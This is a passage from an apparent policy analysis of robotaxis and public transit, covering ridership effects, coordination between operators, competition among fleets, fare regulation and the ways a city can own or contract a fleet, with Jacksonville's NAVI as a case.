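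The benefit is larger on a line with fewer trains. With four trains an hour, the average wait is 7.5 minutes and each extra rider is worth about $2.50 to the others. The benefit shrinks if people plan around a timetable and disappears on a line that already runs as many trains as the track allows, where extra riders only make the trains more crowded. The argument also depends on the agency spending the subsidy on more trains. There are other grounds for a subsidy. A report from the MIT Mobility Initiative on Muni, San Francisco's bus and tram operator, counts benefits to people who rarely or never ride.

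#### What happens when riders leave

If 1,800 of the original 9,000 riders switched to robotaxis, the agency could cut the service from ten trains to eight. The other 7,200 would then wait an average of 3.75 minutes, and some of them would leave too. If each service cut reduces ridership by about half as much, in percentage terms, as it reduces the number of trains, each cut would lead to a smaller one. The cuts would stop once 36% of riders had gone, nearly double the original 20%, and the average wait had reached 4.7 minutes.

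The agency can prevent the second round by keeping all ten trains running after the first riders leave. That would cost $6,400 an hour more than running eight, when the agency has just lost the fares of 1,800 people.

Several transit agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area were already close to such cuts in September 2026. *Bumper to Bumper* (2026), a study by the local policy organisation SPUR, reports that BART, Caltrain, Muni and AC Transit were preparing to run trains and buses much less often if they did not get new funding. Their deficits came from the pandemic and lasting changes in commuting, not from robotaxis. But an agency in that position has little money to maintain service if robotaxis start to take its riders.

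Robotaxis have their own economies of density, but in a large fleet the gain from each extra passenger is small, because pickups already take only a minute or two. When a rider leaves an infrequent bus for a large robotaxi fleet, the remaining bus passengers therefore probably lose more time than other robotaxi users save.

### Do the cars take riders or bring them?

Most of the evidence again comes from ride-hailing. In a meta-analysis that Hall cites, estimates of ride-hailing's effect on transit ridership range from a 38.9% fall to a 146% rise, with an average that is close to zero and not statistically significant. Some of the spread must reflect real differences between cities, and some comes from the studies' methods. Ride-hailing also accounts for so few trips that, even if it mostly took riders from buses and trains, the loss would be hard to see in a transit agency's ridership totals.

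Studies of individual trips suggest a worse effect on public transport. A California study used an app to track the travel of 9,600 people. According to 48 Hills (2024), a San Francisco news site, more than half of ride-hailing trips either replaced public transport, walking, cycling or a shared car, or would not otherwise have happened. They replaced public transport more often than any other mode.

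The two kinds of result can both be right, because studies of single trips can miss wider changes in how people travel, as they do with car ownership. Someone may take the train to work more often because a ride home is available when she stays late. Hall notes that a person who drove out can't switch as easily on the way home, because she has to go back for the car.

Waymo's *Clean rides, clear benefits* (2024) reports that 36% of surveyed riders in San Francisco had used its cars to connect to public transport. The company's *Introducing transit rewards* (2026) reports that over half of riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix use public transport. Neither figure shows how often riders combine the two, or how many Waymo rides replaced a bus trip.

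The second announcement, on 22 September, introduced a $2.85 Waymo credit for Bay Area riders who take a Waymo and public transport within two hours of each other and pay for both with the same Visa card. The credit equals a San Francisco bus fare, or about 14% of an average Waymo fare. The offer covers 27 agencies and opened first to Waymo's employees. Waymo is also leasing 40 parking spaces at Caltrain stations, where its cars can wait for passengers.

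The station spaces may help trains more than the credit does. Under the announced rules, someone who took a bus to a restaurant and a Waymo home an hour later would get the credit, even if the Waymo replaced a bus ride back. So would people who already combined transit and Waymo. To learn whether the scheme brings new train passengers, Caltrain would have to compare riders who got the offer with similar riders who did not.

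BART targeted its own Uber discounts more carefully, offering $5 off rides to and from stations it chose partly to avoid drawing many passengers from buses. Hamburg's transit operator runs the robotaxi service itself (Popa, 2026, *Waymo will pay riders $2.85 to also take public transport*), so it has a direct reason to care which trips the cars replace.

Transit advocates quoted in *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) doubt that the credit will help many people. Cyrus Hall estimates that a ride to Caltrain costs $15 to $20, so a commuter who rode both ways would spend $30 to $40 a day before any credit. Adina Levin of Seamless Bay Area sees more use for such rides outside the central cities. She once got off at the wrong BART station in Oakland, found that the bus would make her late, and took an Uber for the last two miles.

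### What happens if nobody coordinates the two

A May 2026 model of Manhattan by Li and colleagues estimates what a city loses when a robotaxi company and a transit agency each act in their own interests. The company chooses its prices, routes and empty driving, the agency chooses how often trains run, and passengers choose between the two based on time and price.

The researchers first calculated the plan with the lowest total cost to society, which includes travel time, road delays and the expense of running both services. They then let each operator make the choice that suited it best, assuming the other was following the plan. The total cost rose by 6 to 7% in light traffic and by 34% in heavy traffic.

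On empty roads, cars are much faster than trains, so the robotaxi company can charge more than is good for the city, while the metro agency runs too many trains to keep its riders. On crowded roads, the company puts out too many cars because it doesn't pay for the delay they cause others. The agency runs too few trains because of the Mohring effect. More frequent trains shorten the wait for every rider, but the agency gains only from the extra riders they attract.

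The 34% is not a forecast. If both operators departed from the plan, each would adjust to the other, and the model did not follow them to the point where neither wanted to change again. In a separate run, the company responded to New York's existing train timetable, and the total cost was more than 50% above the plan's at every level of traffic. By that measure, a timetable that ignores robotaxis raises the total cost more than two selfish operators do.

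Some of the model's assumptions make the size of these losses doubtful. Demand comes from taxi records, so the passengers are people who were already paying for taxis. Each takes either a robotaxi or the train for the whole trip, which leaves out robotaxis that bring people to stations. The model also applies a cost of $320 per vehicle-hour to trains that hold 900 people. American accounts count each carriage as a vehicle, and if the $320 figure does too, the model greatly understates the cost of running frequent trains.

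*On the Interaction between Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Public Transportation Systems* (Salazar, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), which used an earlier model of Manhattan, did allow trips that combine robotaxis and public transport. Coordinating the fleet with public transport reduced travel times, emissions, costs and the number of cars, compared with a fleet working alone. But the model assumed that no company was large enough to influence prices, and the newer model suggests that this assumption matters a good deal when traffic is light.

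Li and colleagues propose that the city pay each operator whatever that operator would gain by abandoning the plan. Going from a plan about 5% worse than the best to the strictest one they tested multiplied the payment by 4.6 in light traffic but by only 1.5 in heavy traffic, so a city with crowded roads would get more for its money.

### Whether robotaxis should replace weak bus routes

Smith and Wansley think cheap robotaxis could take over routes with few passengers, so that cities can invest in busy lines, provided governments subsidise rides for people with low incomes as soon as robotaxis start to replace buses. A subsidised car could serve these riders better than a bus every half hour, especially at night or far from a stop.

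Walker doubts that robotaxis will become affordable, and thinks well-off people judge too easily from their own experience. In the Los Angeles survey, the USC Schaeffer Center found that robotaxi users were mostly younger and more educated. Walker also argues that everyone loses when poorer people can't get around, because employers can't fill jobs, and people without a bus buy old cars or ask for lifts, which adds to traffic.

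Both sides would keep the busy lines. They disagree about whether poorer riders would actually get subsidies and keep them, and Walker's side has some reason to worry, given the amounts involved. Cutting the price of a $15.99 ride to the $2.85 bus fare would take a subsidy of $13.14, or about $525 a month for someone who commutes both ways 20 days a month. A ride subsidy is also easier to cut quietly than a bus route, because a city can trim it a little every year, whereas everyone who rides a bus route notices when it is cut. Cyrus Hall suspects that Waymo's rewards will give politicians an excuse not to improve public transport at all.

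Small versions of the subsidy exist. Los Angeles Metro's Mobility Wallet gives some low-income residents money for travel, which they can now spend on discounted Waymo rides (LAist, *Waymo joins Metro's Mobility Wallet program with discounted trips*). But robotaxi companies have not gone first to the places with the worst buses. An opinion article in Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) complains that 45% of Americans have little or no adequate public transport, and that years of investment in driverless cars have barely changed this.

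Wheelchair users could lose a service even if the subsidy were generous, because most robotaxis lack the ramps that buses have. In September 2026 a disability activist claimed that Waymo's service in Nevada broke accessibility law, and the company said it planned to comply, according to Streetsblog California's *Waymo* page. Smith and Wansley propose requiring every robotaxi to take wheelchairs if the cost allows, and otherwise using a public fund to pay for accessible cars. California already collects five cents per ride-hailing trip for that purpose.

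A city can avoid much of the risk by replacing one bus route at a time and keeping the bus until the replacement has worked through a winter and a few busy holidays. It should count the passengers who change to a train as well as those who ride the bus from end to end. Even if a route carries only ten passengers an hour, if six of them are on their way to a station, losing them would also reduce ridership on the train line that the city means to keep.

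## How many competing operators a city should have

If robotaxis replace a bus route, its passengers will depend on the companies that run the cars. A single company can serve a city with fewer vehicles than several competitors would need, because any passenger can use any idle car. It can also charge more, because passengers have no other robotaxi service to switch to. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how many rides people take per square kilometre.

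### Why two fleets need more cars than one

If two firms each have half of a city's idle cars, and each passenger uses only one firm's app, then under the earlier rule for pickup distances the nearest car a passenger can book is √2 times as far away as with a single firm, or 41% further. With four equal firms, it is twice as far.

In the earlier example city, which covers 500 km² and has 100,000 trips in its peak hour, 2,100 idle cars gave an average pickup time of just over a minute. Splitting them between two firms would raise that to nearly a minute and a half, and another 700 cars would be occupied driving to passengers. To restore the original pickup time, each firm would need 2,100 idle cars of its own.

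The reserve needed for one-minute pickups is the same however many rides the firms give, so duplicating it costs proportionally more where demand is thin:

| Trips in the peak hour | Busy cars | Idle cars, one firm | Extra cars with a second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 36,700 | 2,100 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 3,670 | 2,100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 367 | 2,100 | 85% |

A real firm with only 1,000 trips an hour would accept slower pickups. With an average pickup time of five minutes, it would need about 90 idle cars, and a second firm would add 17%.

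Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, used taxi records from Manhattan, Singapore, San Francisco, Vienna and Curitiba, Brazil, to measure how splitting trips among competing firms affects the number of taxis needed. They drew random samples of 10% to 100% of each city's trips to represent firms with different market shares. Their simulation sent the nearest idle taxi to each request and moved idle taxis towards places where requests were common. They then searched for the smallest fleet that could pick up 95% of passengers within five minutes.

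The fleet was always close to a fixed number of cars plus a number proportional to the trips. The fixed part is the idle reserve, which every firm has to provide for itself, so

*extra vehicles in the city = D × (number of firms − 1)*

where D is the reserve as a share of the fleet that a single firm would need. D was 2.5% in Manhattan, 8.5% in Singapore, 37% in San Francisco and 67% in Curitiba.

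Smaller firms need proportionally more extra vehicles. A firm's fleet has to be larger than its share of a single citywide fleet by a fraction equal to D × (1 ÷ market share − 1). If three firms in Singapore had 50%, 35% and 15% of the trips, they would need 8%, 16% and 48% more vehicles, respectively. A newcomer with 10% of the trips would need 76% more in Singapore, and even in Manhattan it would need 23% more.

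The researchers also fitted a formula that a planner can use for other cities:

*D ≈ 407 ÷ (n + 564) − 8.6 × v ÷ (n + 819)*

Here n is the number of trips per square kilometre per day and v is the traffic speed in km/h. (The published formula has a plus sign before the speed term, but a minus sign fits the study's results, in which faster traffic lowers D.) At 20 km/h, a second firm adds 36% to the fleet at 200 trips per square kilometre per day, 10% at 2,000 and 2% at 10,000.

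Robotaxi demand is still far below that range. Waymo provides 51,000 rides a day in California, or about 44 per square kilometre across its San Francisco and Los Angeles service areas. The formula becomes unreliable below 200, but at today's densities a second fleet would clearly increase the number of cars by a large percentage. That percentage should shrink as ridership grows.

D is probably too high for every city except Manhattan. The trip records for the other cities each come from a single taxi company, so they understate the total number of trips in the market. The simulation also assumes that nobody compares apps. In a separate run where the dispatcher knew the whole day's trips in advance, splitting the market had a much smaller effect everywhere except Manhattan, where the effect was already small. Real forecasts are less accurate, especially for a small firm that sees only its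 own customers.

### When splitting the market adds empty driving

Extra vehicles would matter less for traffic if they stayed parked. *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee, 2017) compares the least empty driving one firm needs with the total for two firms when the same passengers are split between them at random, and proves how the difference changes as demand grows.

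The result depends on whether traffic between distant parts of the city is balanced. Suppose 1,000 people an hour go to the airport and 600 come back. A single firm has to send 400 cars back empty. Two equal firms would each send about 200 back empty, so competition adds no empty driving. By the theorem, the extra empty driving caused by competition in such unbalanced cases shrinks towards zero as demand grows.

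Now suppose 1,000 people travel each way between the airport and the city. A single firm needs no empty trips. With two firms, chance will leave one with too many cars at the airport and the other with too many in the city, and each will send about 18 empty cars back the other way, making about 36 empty trips in total. This extra driving grows with the square root of demand, so with a hundred times as many passengers there would be about 360 empty trips, but their number relative to passenger trips would fall from 1.8% to 0.18%.

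Competing firms add a lot of empty driving when their market shares differ by place. If one of two firms has the best pickup spot at the airport, it might carry 60% of the people leaving the airport but only 40% of those going there. For every 1,000 passengers each way, each firm would then send 200 cars empty. Together, those empty trips equal 20% of passenger trips, however large the market becomes. A city therefore has more reason to worry about firms that dominate different districts than about two firms that compete everywhere.

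Séjourné and colleagues found both balanced and unbalanced hours in New York taxi records, sometimes one right after the other. Their model leaves out prices and assumes that each firm has enough cars.

Splitting the market also makes pooled rides harder to arrange. Two people going the same way can share a car only if they use the same firm, and if two firms split the market equally, the chance of that is one half. Smith and Wansley note that Lyft, which has a smaller network than Uber, mostly gave up pooled rides in 2023.

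### What a monopoly does to fares

The fleet studies assume that people take the same trips whatever the fare. A monopoly would probably raise fares and carry fewer people, which would account for some of the vehicles it appears to save.

*Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Turan and Alizadeh, 2020) models a robotaxi market with one or two firms. Each firm sets a fare for every pair of districts, sends empty cars where it needs them, and pays for electricity and the use of each car. Riders compare the fares with what a ride is worth to them, which is at most $50, and may decide not to travel. The demand comes from Manhattan taxi trips on one afternoon in May 2019.

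With two firms, fares were 20% lower and people took 44% more rides. Each firm earned 43% less than the monopoly. The total benefit to riders, meaning the difference between what their rides were worth to them and what they paid, doubled. The results depend heavily on how much riders care which firm they use:

| Share of a ride's value that is the same with either firm | Fares | Rides | Profit per firm | Benefit to riders |
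|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20% | +44% | −43% | 2 times |
| 80% | −58% | +73% | −68% | 3 times |
| 100% | −89% | +104% | −100% | 4.2 times |

Two firms that each earn 57% of the monopoly's profit together earn 14% more than the monopoly. Competition on price alone could not raise total profit. In the model, some people much prefer one firm to the other and travel less when it is unavailable, so part of the apparent benefit of competition in the first row comes from variety.

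The firms in the model are identical, can have as many cars as they like and save nothing by being large. These assumptions make competition look better than it is, most obviously in the last row, where neither firm could pay for its software. The earlier cost estimates for Waymo's Ojai, in which depreciation and insurance make up 72% of direct costs, allow a rough correction. If adding a second firm requires 2.5% more cars, as in Manhattan, each ride costs about 2% more, which is small next to a 20% cut in fares. In Curitiba, which would need 67% more cars, each ride would cost nearly 50% more, and riders could pay more than they would under a monopoly.

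Competition may also improve the technology. Smith and Wansley argue that an engineer whose idea one company rejects can take it to another. They also argue that two independently designed driving systems could eventually back each other up in the same car, as duplicate systems do in aircraft. A second fleet also helps when the first one fails. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street, some in intersections, and the company suspended service until the next day. A rival with different software might have kept running, although dark traffic lights could have stopped it too.

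#### Regulating a monopoly's fares

A city could accept a single robotaxi firm and control its fares. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) compares three ways of setting the fare in a model where all commuters take one congested road, either in their own cars or in robotaxis. The firm has a fixed cost and an additional cost for each rider.

Suppose the fixed cost is $16,000 a day and each rider costs another $5. At a fare of $5, 10,000 people ride, and every extra dollar puts off 1,000 of them. The model's rules then give these results:

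| Fare rule | Fare | Riders per day | Firm's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more rider | $5 | 10,000 | −$16,000 |
| Average cost, with many riders | $7 | 8,000 | $0 |
| No regulation | $10 | 5,000 | $9,000 |
| Average cost, with few riders | rises until nobody rides | 0 | service ends |

In the two average-cost rows, the city imposes the same rule at different times. If it does so when the firm has 1,000 riders, each must pay $5 plus $16, more than anyone in the example is willing to pay. Riders leave, and the average cost rises further. If the city waits until the unregulated firm has 5,000 riders, the fare drops to $8.20, more people ride, and the fare keeps falling until it reaches $7. The turning point between these two outcomes in the example is 2,000 riders.

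Satsukawa and Takayama therefore suggest letting the monopoly set its own fares until it has grown, then limiting them to average cost. But if investors expect the city to take away the profits as soon as the service succeeds, they may not fund the early losses. A city could reduce that risk by announcing in advance the date the limit will take effect and the return it will permit.

In this model, lower fares can make the city worse off. Robotaxi passengers can use their travel time, so they mind traffic jams less, and low fares can bring too many of them onto the road at the busiest time. If robotaxis do little to increase the road's capacity, even an unregulated monopoly can result in a lower total cost than very low fares would. When fares are set at average cost, widening the road can also make things worse, because some commuters return to their own cars and leave fewer passengers to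 share the fixed cost.

This analysis assumes a fixed number of commuters and the same wait for every robotaxi, and it doesn't account separately for empty driving. The warning about timing is more useful than any particular fare because it assumes only that the fixed cost is large and that riders respond to price.

### Whether robotaxis are a natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Judged by vehicle numbers alone, every city in the taxi study qualifies, because each additional firm needs its own reserve. But the margin in Manhattan is only 2.5%, which would not justify giving up competition, though a margin of 67% might.

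Driving software is a different kind of fixed cost because a firm can use it in many cities. By the earlier calculation, a development budget of $1 billion a year would add 13 cents to each paid mile if one firm ran all of the 350,000 robotaxis that BCG expects in the United States by 2035. Two equal firms, each spending that much on its own software, would have to recover 26 cents a mile. Four would have to recover 52 cents, or 40% of the fare BCG forecasts. On those assumptions, the country could support a few developers but not dozens. It could support more if they also sold their software abroad, and fewer if development cost more than $1 billion a year.

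The number of operators in a city can differ from the number of software developers. Three local operators could license the same software, or three developers could each run the only fleet in a different city. A single dispatcher might be cheapest in a small town even if the national software market is competitive. A town that chose one dispatcher would want to be able to replace its software supplier.

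#### Who has the market in 2026

According to the latest fleet counts, Waymo runs about 78% of the combined Waymo and Tesla fleet. Its share of driverless rides is probably higher, because some of Tesla's cars may still carry a supervisor, but Tesla doesn't publish a comparable count of rides.

Passengers' choice of operator depends on the city, so national market shares are a poor guide to it. Waymo appears to be the only company selling driverless rides in California, where Zoox was still offering free rides in September. Passengers can choose between Waymo and Tesla in at least four cities: Austin, Dallas, Miami and Tampa. In Las Vegas they can choose between Waymo and Zoox.

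San Francisco briefly had two paid driverless services after California let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, charge for rides there in August 2023. The state suspended Cruise's permits that October after a serious crash with a pedestrian, and General Motors later ended the service. New competitors could still arrive, and Zarsky (2026), in *Hailing a Fleeting Moment*, mentions Baidu's Apollo Go as a possible entrant to the US market.

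Waymo dominates the robotaxi market but has limited power over fares for now, because passengers can still take Uber, Lyft or their own cars. Smith and Wansley warn that this power could grow later if robotaxis put other ride services out of business or people sell their cars.

### Keeping the market open

Smith and Wansley would let any company that passes safety checks enter the market with as many cars as it likes. They argue that investors will fund a challenger to Waymo only if it is free to grow. They accept that this could add traffic, and that an established firm could fill the streets with cars to keep rivals out, but they would use road charges to manage traffic.

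Kondor and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their fleet figures, arguing that cities should limit the number of operators while favouring the smaller ones. A limit seems unnecessary in a dense city, where another operator adds few vehicles. It makes more sense where demand is low, though a firm that has to buy many more cars per passenger than its rival may not enter anyway.

Entry fees can keep companies out of a market that is legally open to them. *The Great Butter War Comes for Autonomy*, a Road to Autonomy newsletter article that opposes a 2026 bill for Washington, DC, lists the bill's fees: $1 million to apply, $5 million for the first permit and 15 cents for each mile driven. The $6 million comes to $60,000 per car for a company with 100 cars and $2,000 per car for one with 3,000. The mileage charge per car is the same for both, about $6,600 a year for a car that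 drives 120 miles a day. A city that needs the money could drop the permit fee and raise the mileage charge.

#### Subscriptions and exclusive deals

A passenger who has paid for a year of rides with one company has little reason to try another. This especially hurts a newcomer that serves only part of the city, which could win individual trips but can't replace the whole subscription. Smith and Wansley would allow subscriptions, which protect riders from rising fares and may help them give up a car, but would let riders cancel at any time and get a refund for the unused part.

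Companies also make exclusive deals with each other. *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!* (Denning, 2026) describes how Uber and Waymo went from offering Waymo's cars in Atlanta only through Uber's app to fighting each other's lobbying within about a year. A ban on such deals would let passengers book the same car through several apps, but a partner may invest less in promoting or supporting a service that its rivals can also sell. A time limit on exclusivity would keep some of the incentive to invest.

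#### One app for several fleets

A shared booking system could let several firms operate while avoiding much of the inefficiency of splitting demand among them. Kondor and colleagues suggest that a city or another independent body collect all requests and pass them to every operator. The system could assign the best-placed car to each request, which would need the fewest vehicles, or it could show passengers each firm's price and waiting time and let them choose.

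If passengers always took the nearest car, two equal firms' idle cars would work as one pool and the 41% penalty would disappear. If passengers chose the cheapest car instead, some would wait for one from further away, so part of the penalty would remain, but firms would compete harder on price. Sharing data on where requests come from would also help small firms position their cars.

Firms may need to share only part of the market. Séjourné and colleagues point out that chance imbalances between firms grow much more slowly than the number of rides, so a modest proportion of drivers working for several firms could offset them. Robotaxis that accept bookings from several apps would have the same effect.

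Waymo's decision to end its exclusive deal with Uber suggests that the largest firm won't join such a system unless a law requires it. Smith and Wansley think regulators may need to make dominant firms open their services to other apps, while letting small firms choose. Finland requires transport companies to give other businesses access to their schedules and prices, but the European Commission has largely abandoned a plan to extend parts of this approach across the EU. The shared app also needs supervision, because a private company that controlled all the bookings could itself become a monopoly.

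### Fare rules and a single contract

Rules can protect passengers even if one company wins the market. Smith and Wansley worry most about people who have sold their cars. A company could guess who they are from how rarely they turn down a high fare, and charge them more, so anyone who expected this would keep a car.

One proposal would require a company to charge everyone the same fare for the same trip when demand is the same. Fares could still rise at busy times. The company would report every fare to a regulator, who could check whether similar trips cost the same.

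The rule has drawbacks. Poorer passengers would lose the discounts that personal pricing sometimes gives them. Published fares could help rival firms avoid undercutting each other, though Smith and Wansley doubt this would change much, since pricing software can learn to avoid undercutting anyway. A company could also raise fares in small areas where many people have given up their cars, so the regulator may have to set a minimum size for pricing zones.

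None of this stops a monopoly from raising everyone's fare. To prevent that, Smith and Wansley would give regulators the power to set fares and hope the threat of using it is enough. They advise against starting with traditional taxi regulation, which combined fixed fares with limits on entry. Taxi companies that couldn't lower their fares had little reason to cut costs or improve service.

The plan also covers emergencies. A profit-seeking firm won't keep extra cars for an evacuation that may never happen, and in California it generally couldn't pay for them by raising fares more than 10% during a declared emergency. The state would decide how many cars the industry must have available, assign each company a portion based on its market share, and compensate the companies. It would also test the fleets in exercises, since cars that stop when communications fail could block an evacuation route.

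Another option is to make companies compete for a contract instead of for each passenger. The city would invite bids to run its only fleet for a fixed period and choose the best combination of fares, waiting times and coverage. It would get the smaller fleet and know the fare in advance, whether the winner was a private company or a public operator. But passengers would have no other fleet to use if this one failed, and at the next auction the winner would have depots, local data and customers that its rivals lacked.

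Choosing a single operator by tender suits a small or spread-out city, where a second fleet would increase the number of cars needed by a large percentage and may never arrive. In a dense city, two or three fleets on a shared app would probably serve passengers better. Most American robotaxi markets still have too few rides to show whether they can support competing fleets, so any exclusive contract signed now should be short, and the city should own the depots and trip data that the next bidder would need.

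## How a city can own, commission or license a fleet

A city can control a robotaxi service without buying all of it. Five things can have different owners: the vehicles, the depots where they charge, the dispatch system that sends them to passengers, the driving software, and the right to operate on public roads.

Some parts of a fleet are more useful for a city to own than others. A well-placed depot outlasts several generations of cars, and any later operator can use it. A vehicle wears out in a few years and usually carries sensors that suit one company's software, so a city that lost its software supplier might be left with cars that need drivers. Developing driving software costs far more than one city could pay. A dispatch system costs much less, and it determines which neighbourhoods have a car nearby.

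Two public services show how a city can buy the parts separately. The *U2C NAVI Case Study* lists the suppliers for NAVI, a van route in Jacksonville, Florida. Kunde describes who provides what for ALIKE, a Hamburg trial of shuttles that passengers will book by app.

| | Jacksonville's NAVI | Hamburg's ALIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Ford vans | Volkswagen and Holon |
| Driving software | Oxa | Mobileye |
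| Dispatch | None needed on a fixed route | MOIA, a Volkswagen company |
| Daily operation | Beep, under a $36 million contract | MOIA and Hochbahn, which runs the city's metro and buses |
| Public body in charge | Jacksonville Transportation Authority | City of Hamburg, which commissions and pays Hochbahn |

Waymo supplies its own software, dispatch and app in San Francisco. Kunde finds that technology companies usually run driverless fleets in the United States and China, while public transport companies often run them in Europe.

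### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who sets fares | Who sets fleet size | Who bears losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-run fleet | Council or appointed board | The same body, through its budget | Taxpayers |
| Private operator under contract | Usually the city | The city, or the operator if the contract specifies only the service | Depends on how the city pays |
| Private fleet under licence | The company, within any limits in the licence | The company, up to any cap | Its investors |
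| Drivers' cooperative | The members | The members | The members and their lenders |

#### A city-run fleet

The city approves a budget, buys cars, licenses driving software and hires people to run the service. It sets fares and operating hours, and covers any costs that fares don't. Jacksonville's transport board has this role. In May 2026 it voted 7–0 for a $139.2 million budget and for bus fare changes to help close an expected $17.5 million deficit, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *JTA cutting services, increasing fares to make up for projected budget deficit* (2026).

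Such a fleet typically fails when the public budget falls short, even if passengers still want the service. Officials can also keep an empty service running because they promised it would work.

#### A private operator under contract

The city describes the service it wants, invites bids and pays the winner. In a gross-cost contract, the city keeps the fares and pays the operator for providing the service. In a net-cost contract, the operator keeps the fares and receives a fixed subsidy.

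Suppose the fare is $4 and each ride costs $2.40 to run, as in the earlier estimate for Waymo's Ojai. If passengers take 200,000 fewer rides than expected in a year, fare revenue is $800,000 lower than expected and running costs are $480,000 lower. The city loses the $320,000 difference under the first kind of contract, provided its payments fall with running costs, and the operator loses it under the second.

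The unit of payment also affects how an operator uses its cars. An operator paid for each hour a car is available has little reason to fill it, while one paid for each ride would rather make three short trips in the centre than one long trip from the outskirts.

These contracts often fail because a firm bids too low and asks for more money once the city depends on it. The firm may also leave. The bus company Stagecoach withdrew from all its driverless projects in Britain, including the country's first full-sized driverless bus route, as Stonham (2025) reported in *Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials*. Several projects then had to look for another operator.

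#### A private fleet under licence

Under licensing, the company asks the city for permission to operate, accepts conditions and otherwise runs the business as it likes. The city risks little money but has few ways to enforce the conditions. If serving an outlying district costs $2 million a year and the fine for neglecting it is $500,000, the company will pay the fine. Withdrawing the licence is a stronger penalty, but it would also leave passengers without a service. A company that dislikes the conditions can leave and ask the state to overrule the city, as happened with Uber and Lyft in Austin.

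#### A drivers' cooperative

Members of a cooperative contribute money, borrow the rest of what they need, buy cars and license software. They elect managers and divide the surplus. No cooperative appears to run a driverless fleet yet.

By the earlier figures, an Ojai giving 16 rides a day at Waymo's Bay Area fare would earn about $66,000 a year after running costs, depreciation and insurance, or about $17,000 at eight rides a day. The costs of depots and the software licence would still have to come out of that. A bad year could ruin a member with most of their savings in one car.

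A successful cooperative may also stay too small. Suppose a cooperative has 100 members, each with one car, who share $6.6 million a year, and 20 more cars would raise the total to $7.2 million. The cars are worth buying, but if 20 new members join with them, each member's share falls from $66,000 to $60,000, so the existing members would vote against the expansion. They could hire workers instead of admitting members, but the cooperative would then become more like an ordinary company.

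### What a contract cannot specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) sets out the best-known economic theory of when governments should run a service themselves, and applies it to prisons. The theory starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. Nobody can list every situation in advance, so whoever owns the service decides what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover.

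In the model, the person running a service can look for ways to cut costs, some of which reduce quality, and for ways to improve quality. A private contractor keeps all the savings from cutting costs. To be paid for a quality improvement, it has to negotiate a price with the government, and by assumption the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change and receives only a small part of the benefit, because the government could carry out much of the idea without the manager.

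The example below assumes that a public manager gets 5% of any net gain. Developing the first idea costs $200,000 in effort, and developing either of the others costs $1 million.

| Idea | Effect per year | Private contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop keeping idle cars in the outskirts | Saves $3 million, costs passengers $5 million | Does it, and keeps $3 million | Doesn't, because the government would refuse |
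| Design a much better wheelchair ramp | Worth $4 million to passengers | Does it, and gets $2 million | Doesn't, for a reward of $200,000 |
| Design a slightly better ramp | Worth $1.5 million to passengers | Doesn't, for a reward of $750,000 | Doesn't, for a reward of $75,000 |

Private owners therefore work harder at both cutting costs and developing new ideas, but they cut costs too far because they ignore the harm to passengers. By this reasoning, a city should run the service itself if cost-cutting could do serious damage that the contract can't prevent and if new ideas matter little. It should contract out if it can measure quality or if competition protects quality.

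#### Waiting times, poor areas and wheelchairs

Waiting times are much easier to specify in a contract than the treatment of prisoners, because the dispatch system records every request. But an operator can still meet a badly written target by serving people worse. Suppose 900 passengers in the centre wait 3 minutes and 100 in the outskirts wait 15, for an average of 4.2 minutes. If the operator refuses 60 of the requests from the outskirts, the average among people who get a ride falls to 3.5 minutes.

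A contract can require a maximum wait in each district and count refused requests as failures, but it may not cover a new housing estate, a closed hospital or an operator that always picks people up on the far side of a busy road. Whoever controls dispatch will decide how to handle such cases, so a city has good reason to own the dispatch system even if it owns no cars.

Wheelchair access is harder to specify because passengers may need help as well as a ramp. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Treasure Island Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Pilot Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) describes three public shuttles that Beep ran with an attendant on board. The attendant put out the ramp by hand, helped passengers and drove through junctions with stop signs. An operator that removed the attendant to save money would need an automatic ramp and some way to help passengers secure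 their wheelchairs. A contract that asks only for "accessible vehicles" could leave passengers without that help.

### The case against public owners

The theory makes public ownership look safer partly because it assumes that the government wants what is best for its residents. A real government may want to launch a service before an election, put off replacing cars to balance this year's budget, or approve a project whose costs keep rising because nobody involved loses their own money.

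Private owners don't always neglect poorer passengers. *Informal and Privatized Transit* (2026) describes the private minibuses and similar services that often carry 50–100% of public transport trips in cities in developing countries, at little or no cost to governments. They go where many people will pay a small fare. This argument applies less strongly to robotaxis, because their operator has to recover the price of an expensive car from few passengers at a time, but a city shouldn't assume that only a public fleet would serve a poor district.

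#### Jacksonville

Jacksonville's NAVI is the clearest warning about public ownership so far. It opened on 30 June 2025 with 14 nine-passenger vans on a 3.5-mile route through the centre. According to Wilson's *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* (2026), it cost $65 million, including $39.5 million in local money, and every van still has an attendant at the wheel.

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA, 2026) counted just over 15,200 passengers in NAVI's first year, or about 42 a day. Ridership fell by about 15% between the first six months and the next six, as Action News Jax reported in *‘Ready to pull the plug’* (2026). The authority introduced a $1.75 fare in October 2025 and removed it in December, according to Jacksonville Today (2026). Making travel free again didn't bring people back. Jacksonville Today also put early ridership at just over 100 a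 day, which looks too high, because NAVI's best month, August 2025, had 1,924 passengers, or about 92 per weekday even if nobody rode at weekends.

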